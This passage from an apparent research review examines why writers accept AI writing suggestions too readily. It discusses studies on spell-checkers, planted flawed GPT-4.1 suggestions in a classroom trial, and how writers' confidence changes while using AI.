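Self-doubt can lead writers to accept edits they should check, by raising their estimate of p above its true value. Suppose the tool's edit is better 80% of the time, but an insecure writer believes it is better 95% of the time. They will accept "approved" without checking, because its harm of 15 is below their threshold of 20.2. Their average result is −1.40, whereas checking would have given them 0.56. Overconfidence has the opposite effect, leading writers to check or reject edits they could safely have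 accepted.

Overestimating an AI's accuracy may do more harm than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, when errors are fairly common, believing that an AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does leads to nearly five times the loss of believing that it makes ten times as many. Overestimating the AI also looks efficient at first, because the work takes less time and the harm from missed errors comes later.

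Beck and colleagues found that participants with a more favourable view of AI let more wrong figures stand, which fits this account. This is only a correlation, and attitudes to AI are not the same as self-doubt, but both could raise a person's estimate of p. The researchers also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and this made no difference to how people handled the next seven. Nobody told the participants which figures were wrong, so those who saw three wrong figures first may not have realised it.

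Self-doubt could also raise the other costs. A second-language writer may need longer to compare two wordings and may struggle to think of a third if neither seems right. Such a writer could accept more edits than a confident one even if both thought equally highly of the tool.

### Discomfort at refusing a person

Refusing advice can feel like accusing the adviser. In an essay for TIME, Sunita Sah, who studies advice and compliance, describes a field experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man asked 253 passengers to complete a survey in return for either $5 or entry in a lottery that paid slightly less on average. Without any advice, 8% chose the lottery. That rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 42% when he also disclosed that he would receive a bonus if they chose it.

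The disclosure made passengers trust him less, yet more of them followed his advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, who ran the experiment, attribute this partly to insinuation anxiety, the fear that refusing advice will signal distrust of the adviser. After the disclosure, turning down the lottery might suggest that a passenger thought the man was biased, which it would not have done before.

The change in behaviour is better established than the explanation. The rise from 8% to 20% could have been due to chance. The further rise after the disclosure was large among women, from 15% to 47%, but did not appear among men. Passengers' own reports of insinuation anxiety rose only slightly, and some passengers may just have wanted to help the man earn his bonus.

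*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, shows how much the pressure depends on the adviser's presence. Participants chose between two lotteries, and the adviser earned a reward if they chose the one that was clearly worse. When the adviser disclosed the reward and recommended the worse lottery, 88% of participants chose it in front of the adviser. When the adviser left and they could choose again, only 50% stayed with it.

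Whether people followed the advice also depended on what the adviser knew. In another experiment, 92% took the bad recommendation when the adviser told them about the reward in person, but only 47% did when they learned of it from written instructions and knew the adviser was unaware that they had. People seem to find it much easier to refuse when nobody can take it personally.

### Whether the discomfort carries over to software

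People might act as if a writing tool had feelings to hurt. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, had 30 people work with a text-based computer and then rate its performance on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, much as people rate an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer is the one asking. Results were similar for another 30 people whose computers used a voice.

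Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment with a larger sample of 132 people and did not find the effect. In the original version, which Nass's group first published in 1994, people gave a computer an average rating of 5.6 when they answered on that computer and 4.5 when they answered on a different one. In the replication, both averages were 5.7.

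Heyselaar suggests that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new. Alternatively, today's participants may have assumed that all computers are connected, and so were polite to both computers. The original result also came from only 20 people in the two computer groups, so it may have been exaggerated.

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people should still respond socially to chatbots because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and behave much more like people, though this is an expectation rather than a finding. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites evidence that people use face-saving phrases even with AI-based robots. But Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred to an interviewer and tried to appease them more when they believed the interviewer was a human rather than a computer. *One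 size fits all?* also reports that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans.

In ordinary use, people don't seem to worry much about offending chatbots. Shao and colleagues classified users' tone as blunt in 81.5% of conversations, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. Probably few people who give blunt instructions feel awkward about rejecting the result, though some may.

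Some people may accept more suggestions from an AI because it puts no social pressure on them. Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI?*, studied attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about rejection in close relationships. In two experiments, 196 and 248 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, as Logg's participants had. More anxious people moved their guesses further towards an AI's advice, but not towards a human's. The researchers suggest that AI appeals to anxious people because it seems objective and poses no social threat.

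The experiments did not measure whether people felt threatened, and guessing weights is very different from revising prose. But if this idea is right, an anxious writer might accept an AI's edits because the AI feels safe, not because refusing feels rude. They might also ask a chatbot for help with a draft they would never show a colleague.

No study appears to have measured how uncomfortable writers feel when they reject an AI's edit. Indirect evidence suggests the discomfort is usually small, especially for an underlined suggestion that the writer can ignore without replying to anyone. It could be greater in a chat, where the writer has to send the AI a refusal after a friendly and helpful exchange.

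### Blame and regret

Blame comes from other people, so it doesn't depend on how a writer feels about software. In the TIME essay, Sah writes that people often follow bad advice because they expect doing so to shield them from blame. She adds that following it tends to make their regret worse, because they ignored their own better judgement. A writer who doubted "approved" but accepted it anyway may feel more foolish than one who never noticed the change.

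The model can include fear of blame in the cost of rejecting an edit. Suppose a writer thinks an edit is bad but sees a 10% chance that it is right, and that the blame for wrongly rejecting it would be 5. The expected blame is 0.5, which raises the cost of rejecting from 0.2 to 0.7. The writer should then accept even an edit they believe makes the text worse, as long as they expect it to do less than 0.7 of harm.

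This pressure should be strongest for spelling and grammar, where a reader can prove that the tool was right. An employee who leaves "comittee" in a report after the software underlines it will look careless. If the employee keeps "a good long while" after the software suggests cutting it, a manager who prefers formal prose may complain, but nobody can prove that the phrase should have been cut.

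## Experiments with planted mistakes

Some experiments measure over-reliance by using errors that are as easy to prove as the misspelling "comittee". Researchers put these into a text, or into a tool's suggestions, and count how many of the errors people let through.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways people rely too heavily on automated tools. They may act on bad advice (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it (an error of omission). *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) applies both terms to scientific writing. In the committee example, accepting "approved" is an error of commission. If the writer had also got the meeting date wrong and left it because the tool marked only the spelling, that would be an error of omission. Acceptance rates can't reveal errors of omission because the tool made no suggestion in those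 cases.

How many planted errors participants miss depends partly on how hard the errors are to spot. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to judge AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, and the draft repeated it. The researchers chose errors that an AI might plausibly make and avoided glaring ones. The other two tasks had no planted errors, so that a participant who distrusted everything would also make mistakes. These participants were judging an AI's draft rather than edits to their own, but the same choices arise in any experiment of this kind, because an error that nearly everyone catches or nearly everyone misses is a poor measure of how careful people are.

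### Spelling checkers and skilled writers

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word. Students edited a business letter that contained 15 planted items. Five were real errors that Word flagged, and five were real errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The other five were correct passages that Word flagged as wrong. For example, according to CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness*, Word treated the surname in "Bales has proven himself" as a plural and suggested changing "has" to "have".

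Wrong flags could also change a text's meaning. Given the correct sentence "Multiple regression was run", Word suggested "regressions". If the writer accepted, Word then suggested changing "was" to "were". The result, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical but describes a different analysis. Like "approved", it looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what happened.

By 2005 the team had tested 65 students, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. They divided the students into strong and weak groups by their verbal scores on university admission tests.

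| Planted item | Effect of the checker on strong scorers | Effect of the checker on weak scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, flagged | Left fewer errors | Left fewer errors, with a larger gain |
| Correct text, flagged | Spoiled more correct text | Spoiled more correct text |
| Real error, not flagged | Left nearly twice as many errors | Did somewhat worse |

Students with strong verbal skills found more errors than weaker students when they worked alone, but both groups followed the checker's wrong flags at about the same rate. With the checker on, the stronger students also lost their advantage in finding errors that it had missed.

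News reports had already given more dramatic figures for the study's 33 undergraduates. According to CBS News, strong scorers made an average of 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while weak scorers made 12.3 without it and 17 with it. Both averages with the software exceed the 15 planted items, so they must include something else, perhaps new errors that the students introduced. In *Cognitive fit and an intelligent agent for a word processor*, Galletta, Everard and colleagues (2003) also analysed 33 undergraduates and reported general support for the prediction that the software would improve performance.

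A single total means little because it depends on the mix of errors. Word either missed an error or flagged correct text in 10 of the 15 planted items, but it would have looked much more helpful in a letter full of ordinary typing errors.

Which writers the checker harms most is also unclear. According to the 2003 paper, it could make non-experts perform worse, but in the full group of 65 it hurt strong scorers more. The finding that skill offers little protection is tentative, because there were only about 16 students for each combination of skill and software.

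Galletta's team thought strong scorers relied on the checker and stopped looking for errors themselves. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, who later ran another spell-checking experiment, suggest a different explanation. A strong speller who reads "similar rolls" may hesitate, see no underline and decide the word must be right, whereas a weak speller may not notice a problem, so the missing underline makes no difference. If this is correct, the strong scorers were still reading carefully but used the checker to settle their doubts. Counting the errors left in the letter can't show which explanation is right.

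Poor spellers, too, may take less care when they have a spelling checker. In *But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled*, 64 students corrected a prepared story and wrote one of their own, with or without a checker. Poor spellers gained more from the checker when correcting the prepared story, but they were also more likely than good spellers to say they put less effort into spelling when they had it. In their own stories, students with the checker made fewer spelling errors overall but just as many homophone errors, such as "witch" for "which".

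Knowledge of the subject may protect people better than general verbal skill does. The experts labelling medical text in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* mostly rejected incorrect labels and accepted more than 99% of fully correct suggestions. But the experts who received suggestions added fewer labels of their own, which suggests that the tool made them less likely to look for what it had missed. The study doesn't show how much of the experts' success came from expertise, because it included no novices for comparison.

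### Changing how readily the tool raises an alert

A spelling checker that flags words more readily catches more errors but also flags more correct words. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) tested whether the best setting depends on the person using it. They asked 47 people to edit four passages with a simulated spelling checker, which was set to be more sensitive for two passages and less sensitive for the other two. The checker marked suspect words in red but didn't suggest replacements, and the researchers warned everyone that it made mistakes.

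The checker's sensitive setting flagged all 13 misspellings in an easy passage, along with nine correct words. The cautious setting flagged only three correct words but missed six misspellings, so the checker made nine mistakes with either setting.

On average, the setting made little difference. People left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the sensitive setting and 7.5 with the cautious one. But on easy passages, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the cautious one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the better editors did about equally well with both.

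The 30% figure may not be replicated in another group. The researchers hadn't predicted which setting would suit whom, and only one of their eight tests of whether the better setting depended on ability was statistically significant. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. The evidence that the best setting depends on ability and difficulty together is firmer, since three of the four tests were significant.

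Participants also typed 30 dictated words as a separate test of spelling ability. Across the four passages, the better spellers left 23 misspellings on average and the worse spellers left 36. But both groups turned about the same number of correct words into misspellings (7.3 for the better spellers and 7.6 for the worse). A person can know how to spell a word and still abandon the correct spelling when the software marks it red. This agrees with Galletta's finding on wrong flags.

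Participants also didn't reliably recognize which setting helped them more, even though every spelling error is provable. After up to 15 minutes with each setting, 35 of the 47 preferred one to the other, but they weren't significantly more likely to prefer the one with which they made fewer errors.

### A classroom trial with eight suggestions

Language models suggest changes to arguments and evidence as well as words. Tao and colleagues ran a trial to test how people respond to such suggestions about their own drafts. Students on a data science course had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to test their position in a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then generated eight suggestions for each draft, one sound and one flawed on each of four topics.

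| Topic | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Add accurate and relevant theory | Add an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references |
| Data | Give relevant details of data collection | Add an irrelevant data source |
| Analysis | Make a feasible improvement to the method | Add an illogical interpretation of possible results |
| Writing | Fix a real problem of clarity, organisation or grammar | Put the main hypothesis after a long background section |

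The first author checked 152 of the suggestions. All the flawed ones had the intended flaw, but five that were meant to be sound also had problems. Students were therefore occasionally right to reject a supposedly sound suggestion.

Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. They chose which ones to apply, and the model then rewrote the draft. This differs slightly from reviewing tracked changes, because the students decided before they saw the full revision. The drafts were also not always entirely the students' own work, since 59 of the 129 students in the main comparison said they had used AI while drafting, mostly to improve the writing.

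The researchers randomly assigned students to one of three groups. Students in the batch group first chose whether to accept all the suggestions, reject all of them or accept some. The second group accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. The third group did the same but also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Batch | Item by item | Item by item, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
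| Number of students | 62 | 65 | 64 |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | Not measured | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | Not measured | 65% | 41% |
| Median decision time, students who accepted all eight | Not reported | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median decision time, other students | Not reported | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

When students didn't have to give reasons, they accepted sound suggestions only 16 percentage points more often than flawed ones. When they had to, the gap was 45 points. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, which could easily be due to chance. Acceptance of flawed ones fell for all four types of flaw, and the overall fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. Having to give reasons seems to have made students more discerning without making them less willing to take good advice.

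Fewer students accepted everything when they had to give reasons, but that explains only part of the improvement in telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. The figures imply that, among students who rejected at least one of the eight suggestions, the item-by-item group accepted about 73% of the sound ones and 49% of the flawed ones, while the group that gave reasons accepted about 83% and 30%.

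### The reasons students wrote

Many students who accepted flawed suggestions gave reasons that could apply to almost any suggestion, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on general rules. One accepted the fabricated theory because "extra evidence always nice", and several assumed that another data source would strengthen the analysis. These rules are reasonable in academic writing, but the students didn't check whether they applied to the particular suggestion.

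Some students justified accepting a change by repeating the tool's explanation for it. Tao and colleagues found seven such reasons for the suggestion to delay the main hypothesis. The tool's explanation was that the new structure would improve the flow or readability, and the students cited these benefits without considering whether the structure suited a proposal. An explanation can therefore give a writer a reason to accept an edit without helping them judge it.

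Some students rejected a flawed suggestion without finding the flaw. Twenty-two students identified the faulty logic in the suggested interpretation of results, but only 14 of the 64 mentioned a factual problem with the fabricated theory. Some had looked for the theory or its source, some noticed that it conflicted with what they knew about learning, and others were unsure that it was true.

More students (24) rejected the fabricated theory because it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Those 18 made the right decision, but they might have accepted another fabricated theory if it had supported their side. Some of their reasons also suggested that they thought academic writing should avoid counterarguments, a belief that would lead them to reject good advice elsewhere.

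A few students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. They may have examined each one carefully or simply found a phrase that satisfied the form. They get a perfect score on the over-reliance measure either way, so the 41% figure probably overstates how well students detected flaws.

Some students recognised the fabrication because they knew learning theory, and requiring reasons couldn't give the others that knowledge. Tao and colleagues warn that the requirement might therefore widen the gap between well-prepared students and the rest, but they couldn't test this because they had no measure of what each student already knew.

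### Clicks, time and reasons

The researchers expected that making students judge each suggestion separately would reduce wholesale acceptance, but it didn't. Almost a third of the item-by-item group accepted all eight suggestions, even though accepting a suggestion took the same kind of choice as rejecting it and so saved no clicks. This counts against the idea that people accept everything mainly to save clicks.

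These students took a median of 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per suggestion, which is very little time to compare a proposed theory or data source with one's own draft. In the model of checking and rejection costs, they were avoiding the reading and thinking that checking requires.

The trial doesn't rule out a smaller effect of clicks. With groups of this size, the results are compatible with the batch format raising wholesale acceptance by up to about 18 percentage points or lowering it by up to about 15. The batch group also had an easier choice than many chatbot users have, because the first screen included an "accept some" option. Wholesale acceptance might be higher with a chatbot that only offers a yes-or-no choice about applying every edit.

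A technical fault further limits what the batch group can show. Students who chose to accept some suggestions could then select only one. Their initial choice to accept some remained valid, so the 32% figure is usable, but the data don't show which suggestions they would have accepted. It is therefore unknown whether the batch format makes people worse at separating sound suggestions from flawed ones.

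The fall in wholesale acceptance among students who gave reasons is less certain than the fall in their acceptance of flawed suggestions. If requiring reasons had no effect, a difference as large as the one observed (31% versus 16%) would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The comparison with the batch group is right at the usual 5% cut-off, and those two groups differed in how they chose as well as in whether they gave reasons.

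It is also unclear why asking for reasons helped. Writing a reason takes longer than clicking, so the extra time may have helped. The decision times are mild evidence against this explanation. Students who gave reasons and still accepted everything took 123 seconds, about as long as the more selective students who gave no reasons. But the students who gave reasons spent some of that time typing, and nobody measured how long they spent reading. A fairer test would include another group with a writing task of the same length that didn't involve evaluating the suggestions.

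Asking students for reasons might also have hinted that some of the suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues reply that general suspicion should have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too, but they didn't. That is evidence against general suspicion, but a hint could also have made students read more closely, helping them reject the bad suggestions and keep the good ones. If so, a more pointed warning might achieve some of the same benefit with less typing.

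The trial didn't measure how much students trusted the tool or their own drafts, so it can't test the confidence-gap hypothesis. A student who accepted all eight suggestions may have trusted GPT-4.1's edits over their own wording, or may have cared little about an ungraded exercise. Either would count as over-reliance, but only the first would be deference.

### Rarer flaws and flaws of style

Tao and colleagues made half of the suggestions flawed, far more than writers normally encounter, so that they could see differences within a single session. That proportion affects whether requiring reasons is worth the extra time. Among students who didn't accept everything, those giving reasons took about three minutes longer over the eight suggestions. On average, the requirement stopped each student from accepting about one flawed suggestion. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed and students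 judged them equally well, the same three minutes would prevent about a tenth of an acceptance, so each flawed suggestion avoided would take roughly half an hour of extra work. That could be worthwhile to keep a fabricated reference out of a grant application, but hardly to avoid a clumsy phrase in an email.

A study by Biro and colleagues used a lower proportion of errors and readers with more expertise. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation, and four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each reply before sending it. Medical Economics reported that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error.

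Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that doctors sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts without any edits, but 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. So some doctors must have edited a flawed draft and left its error in place, which makes counting edits a poor way to measure how carefully somebody has checked. The doctors were checking an AI's text, so this may not show how they would treat edits to their own writing. But it does suggest that professional knowledge and a lower proportion of errors aren't enough to prevent over-reliance.

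These experiments provide much less evidence about style. Only one of the four flaws in the classroom trial concerned presentation, and even that one broke an identifiable convention of the genre. The researchers studied the students' reasons only for the flawed suggestions, because whether a sound suggestion is helpful can depend on a writer's goals and preferences. A student who rejected a clearer sentence because it no longer sounded like them would count as having rejected good advice.

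To plant flaws of style, researchers could first ask writers what style they want. A writer who wants to sound informal could then receive some edits that fit this aim and others, such as "lengthy discussion", that work against it. Researchers would have to ask before showing any suggestions, because a writer who has already read the smoother version may decide that they wanted to sound formal all along.

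## Experiments that measure writers' confidence

Most experiments with planted mistakes counted the edits people accepted but didn't measure how much they trusted themselves, so they don't show why somebody accepts "approved" in place of "mostly agreed with". Writers may accept edits because they already doubt their drafts. Seeing an AI's polished text next to their own may also create that doubt. If both happen, accepting one edit could make a writer a little more likely to accept the next.

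Researchers have to ask people about their confidence more than once to see whether it changes. The wording of the question matters because someone can become more confident about writing a good report with ChatGPT but less confident about writing one without it.

### Confidence over the course of an essay

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the confidence of 302 native English speakers as they wrote an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. They had 30 minutes to write at least 300 words on a question from an American school exam, and could ask the AI for any help they liked in a chat panel beside their essay.

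Before sending each new message, participants rated their confidence and their trust in the AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The confidence rating, a measure of self-efficacy, was for how confident they were "at this point" in their ability to complete the task on their own. The trust rating was for how much they trusted the AI to support them in completing it.

Self-efficacy fell by an average of 0.115 points per turn (one message and the AI's reply), and trust rose by 0.111. People took between four and five turns on average, so the typical fall over a session was only about half a point. But 27.5% of the writers ended at least two points less confident than they began.

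| | Stayed stable | Fell, then recovered | Ended at least two points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of writers | 171 | 33 | 83 |
| Average self-efficacy before starting | 6.04 | 6.12 | 6.00 |
| Average self-efficacy over the session | 5.95 | 5.04 | 3.70 |
| Feeling of being the essay's author | Strongest | In between | Weakest |

All three groups began near 6, so the writers who lost confidence had started with about as much as the others. Twelve writers ended at least two points higher than they began, and three others rose that far but then fell back.

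The contrast between 83 large falls and 12 large rises is less striking than it looks, because the scale stops at 7 and a writer who starts at 6 or 7 can't rise by two points. Two points is also slightly less than 2.08, which Park and colleagues calculated as the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from measurement error, so a few of the falls may be noise.

Writers who trusted the AI more tended to keep more confidence in themselves. At an average level of trust, self-efficacy fell by 0.115 points per turn, compared with about 0.077 when trust was one point higher. Perhaps writers who expect good help see a polished reply as help, while more sceptical writers see it as evidence that the AI writes better than they do.

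### Asking for edits and asking for reviews

Park and colleagues also sorted the 1,410 messages by purpose. In about 22%, the writer asked the AI to edit, for example by polishing a draft. In another 7%, the writer asked for a review, in which the AI gives an opinion and leaves the changes to the writer.

Writers who ended less confident used a larger share of their messages to ask for edits than writers whose confidence stayed stable. Writers whose confidence recovered used a larger share to ask for reviews than those who ended less confident. The other differences between the groups could have been due to chance, so the study doesn't show that writers who recovered asked for fewer edits than those who didn't.

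The writers who lost confidence were also more likely than those whose confidence stayed stable to ask for a draft and then an edit, or for one edit after another. When an edit follows a draft, the AI may be revising its own text, so these requests were not always about the person's own writing.

Park and colleagues measured how much of the AI's contribution reached the final essay, but didn't record whether writers accepted or rejected each change. They checked how many of the AI's three-word sequences reappeared in the essay, and separately how similar the two texts were in meaning, leaving out anything the AI had repeated from the writer. On both measures, writers who ended less confident had taken more from the AI than stable writers. They also felt less like the essay's author and less in control of the writing. Writers whose confidence recovered felt more like the author than those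 who ended less confident, but less so than stable writers.

The study found no such pattern for changes in trust. Writers whose trust rose by at least two points did not take detectably more from the AI than writers whose trust stayed level. But average trust was already 6 out of 7, which left little variation to study.

### What else could have lowered the ratings

Park and colleagues suggest that writers lose confidence by comparing themselves with a system that produces polished text almost instantly. Each smooth reply looks like another success for the AI and gives writers little evidence of their own ability. When writers hand over the revisions, they also have fewer chances to see that they could have revised the text themselves.

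This is plausible, but the study can't show that the AI caused the fall in confidence, because everybody used it. People writing the same essay alone might have lost confidence too, possibly because of the time limit. A writer with eight minutes left could reasonably doubt that they could finish alone, even if they thought no less of their own prose.

The questions also changed slightly, from academic writing tasks in general at the start to this particular essay in the later ratings. Some of the early fall may therefore have come from reading the exam question.

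It is also unclear whether asking for edits lowers confidence. Writers chose their own requests, so those who were already losing confidence may have asked for edits because of it. A difficult topic could also have both lowered confidence and led writers to ask for edits. Self-efficacy was lower on turns with edit requests than on turns with review requests, but writers gave each rating after the AI had replied, so the ratings don't show whether confidence was already lower before the request.

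A more informative analysis would test whether a low rating predicts an edit request in the next message, and whether an edit request predicts a further fall in the rating. Better still, researchers could randomly assign writers to an AI that only edits or one that only reviews.

### Why ChatGPT raised confidence in an earlier experiment

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, appear to have found the opposite. They had 379 people write a short argumentative essay or a story. One group worked alone, another wrote their own text and could send sentences or paragraphs to ChatGPT for polishing, and a third began with a draft by ChatGPT. The polishing was close to a suggested edit, since writers submitted their own words and decided what to do with the result.

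Before and after the task, participants rated their confidence in six kinds of writing on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who wrote essays, confidence in future essays, creative writing and other kinds of text, such as emails and reviews, rose more with polishing than without AI. Among those who wrote stories, polishing made no reliable difference.

Starting from ChatGPT's draft raised people's confidence in other kinds of writing, but not reliably in the kind they had just done. Li and colleagues suggest that people had seen the tool's limits on that task but still hoped it would do better on others.

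For the second set of ratings, participants said how confident they would be doing these tasks in future in the same way as in the experiment. Those who had used ChatGPT were therefore rating their confidence with ChatGPT, whereas Park's participants rated their confidence without it. The two results are compatible, because a writer who comes to depend on a tool could easily feel more confident with it and less confident without it.

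Even the rise in confidence with ChatGPT is uncertain, because the questions before the task didn't specify whether people would be writing alone or with ChatGPT. Someone who has always thought they write emails fairly well alone and very well with ChatGPT might answer 3 before the task and 4 afterwards without having changed their mind. People who wrote alone, by contrast, answered much the same question twice.

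Participants also chose between being paid $3 to write alone and being paid a randomly chosen amount between $1.50 and $4.50 to write with one form of help from ChatGPT. Those who chose ChatGPT may have differed from the others in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments missed.

Those choices are more useful for judging whether self-doubt leads people to seek edits. Li and colleagues used them to estimate how much pay people would give up to have ChatGPT polish their writing.

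| Task | Less confident writers | More confident writers |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essay | $0.26 | $0.08 |
| Story | $0.43 | −$0.36 |

The negative figure means confident storytellers would have wanted an extra 36 cents to work with the polishing tool. Each estimate comes from only about 46 people on average, so the exact amounts are unreliable. But participants rated their confidence before they chose, so using the tool in the experiment can't have caused the difference. Less confident writers may have been less skilled, in which case paying more for help was sensible.

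### When chance decides who gets advice

Colombatto and colleagues ran two experiments on planning events, such as a camping trip or an office recruitment day. In the second, they used random assignment so that people did not choose their own help. Participants wrote out the steps they would take and could draw on a plan written by GPT-4. They were composing a plan rather than revising one, and the task was mostly about content.

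In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, and they chose to see it for 81% of the events. People with less confidence in themselves asked for it more often, as did people with more confidence in the AI. The two kinds of confidence had almost equal and opposite effects, which fits the confidence-gap hypothesis. Both had only a small effect on how much people copied after asking. Just over half of the plans written with advice closely resembled it, compared with 5% of those written without it.

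People who declined the advice became more confident in themselves than those who took it. This difference disappeared in the second experiment, in which the researchers randomly gave 146 people advice on two of the four events and gave 154 people none. The original difference may therefore have come from the decision to decline, or from the sort of people who decline, rather than from managing without AI. Similarly, the results for Park's writers who asked for reviews could reflect the decision to ask, or the sort of people who ask.

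In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice. However, people's earlier ratings predicted their later ones slightly less well if they had seen advice. This suggests that, relative to the group without advice, advice raised the ratings of people who began with low confidence and lowered those of people who began with high confidence. The effect was small and only just statistically significant. These results support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that advice caused self-confidence to rise.

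The question was also ambiguous, because it didn't specify whether people should count the AI's help when reporting how confident they had been in planning the event.

| Study | What people rated after using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Completing this essay on their own | Fell during the session, with no AI-free group for comparison |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Future writing done in the same way, with ChatGPT if they had used it | Rose more than among people who wrote alone, but only for some tasks |
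| Colombatto and colleagues, random assignment | Planning the event they had just finished | Same average with and without advice |
| Colombatto and colleagues, random assignment | Planning a further event, for which nobody received advice | No effect of the earlier advice |

The final row comes closest to testing whether AI use leaves people doubting themselves. Self-confidence fell between the first event and the last, but it fell just as much among people who had received no advice. A fall over one session is therefore weak evidence that AI lowers confidence, and the confidence of Park's essay writers might have fallen similarly without GPT-4.1. However, two pieces of advice about events are much less exposure than a long exchange about one's own prose. People who had received advice may also have expected more advice when they rated their confidence for the last event.

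The experiments also showed that people could feel just as confident while missing more. The researchers had secretly removed important steps from the AI's plans. When they randomly assigned who saw the advice, people who saw it included 18% of the removed steps, compared with 25% for people working alone. Their plans were still more complete overall, because the AI supplied many steps that people working alone left out. More self-confident people included more of the removed steps, with or without advice, but confidence in the AI made no difference.

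### Taking the blame for the AI's mistakes

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that people's confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, drove their decisions to accept or reject an AI's suggestions in chess.

*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022) covers 100 people who each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and chose a final move. They then received feedback on the final move and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The AI was right 80% of the time in one part of the experiment and 20% in the other. Some people started with the more accurate AI and others with the less accurate one.

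Chong and colleagues describe a vicious cycle with the worse AI. A person follows a bad suggestion, learns that the move was poor and blames themselves. Their self-confidence falls, which makes them more likely to follow the next suggestion. The feedback may have encouraged this, because people learned that their final move was bad but not that their own first choice had been better.

This is the clearest evidence that acceptance and self-doubt can increase each other, but the cycle only occurs if writers learn that the result was bad, and they rarely learn this about a single edit of style. A milder version could occur when feedback concerns a whole document. If a manager calls a report stiff and impersonal, the writer may not realise that the accepted edits caused this, and may ask for more of them next time.

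Chess also differs from writing in how much people can learn about the AI from a suggestion. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a suggested move comes without reasoning, so players have little basis for judging the AI. A written plan gives people more to judge, which may explain why confidence in the AI mattered in their experiments. A reworded phrase is almost as short as a chess move, but a writer can still judge whether it sounds right.

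### Borrowing the AI's confidence

Seeing an AI's confidence can also change people's own confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, gave 270 people eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. Each AI prediction came with a confidence score, and these scores averaged 80.4%. Participants always rated their own confidence before seeing the AI's answer.

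Participants' average confidence moved closer to 80.4% once they began working with the AI, rising for some and falling for others. The shift partly persisted in the last 40 cases, which they completed without the AI. The shift was weaker among participants who learned after each case whether they had been right, and in that group it was no longer clear by the final stage.

This experiment also lacked a group that worked without AI throughout. Extreme ratings often become more moderate with repetition, which could explain some of the change. But the gap narrowed when the AI was introduced, which makes the AI a likely cause.

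People became no more accurate as their confidence changed. Without help, they were right about 64% of the time. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so they became more overconfident as their confidence moved closer to the AI's. People whose confidence was a poor match for their accuracy tended to reject more of the AI's correct advice.

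Writing tools rarely show a percentage beside a suggested edit, so this result doesn't transfer directly. The finding about feedback is more relevant, because writers lack feedback on style and so have little to correct a mistaken view of their own ability. The tool's effect on their confidence is harder to predict. A suggestion that appears without any sign of doubt might make some writers more assertive about their own wording, or it might convince them that their wording was wrong.

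### Confidence in the text

Writers can also become more confident in a text without becoming more confident in themselves. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, 297 people with a background in computer science edited research abstracts they were given, some written by the papers' human authors and some by GPT-4o. Participants earned a bonus if at least two of three reviewers approved a randomly selected abstract, and they rated how likely this was on a scale from 0 to 50.

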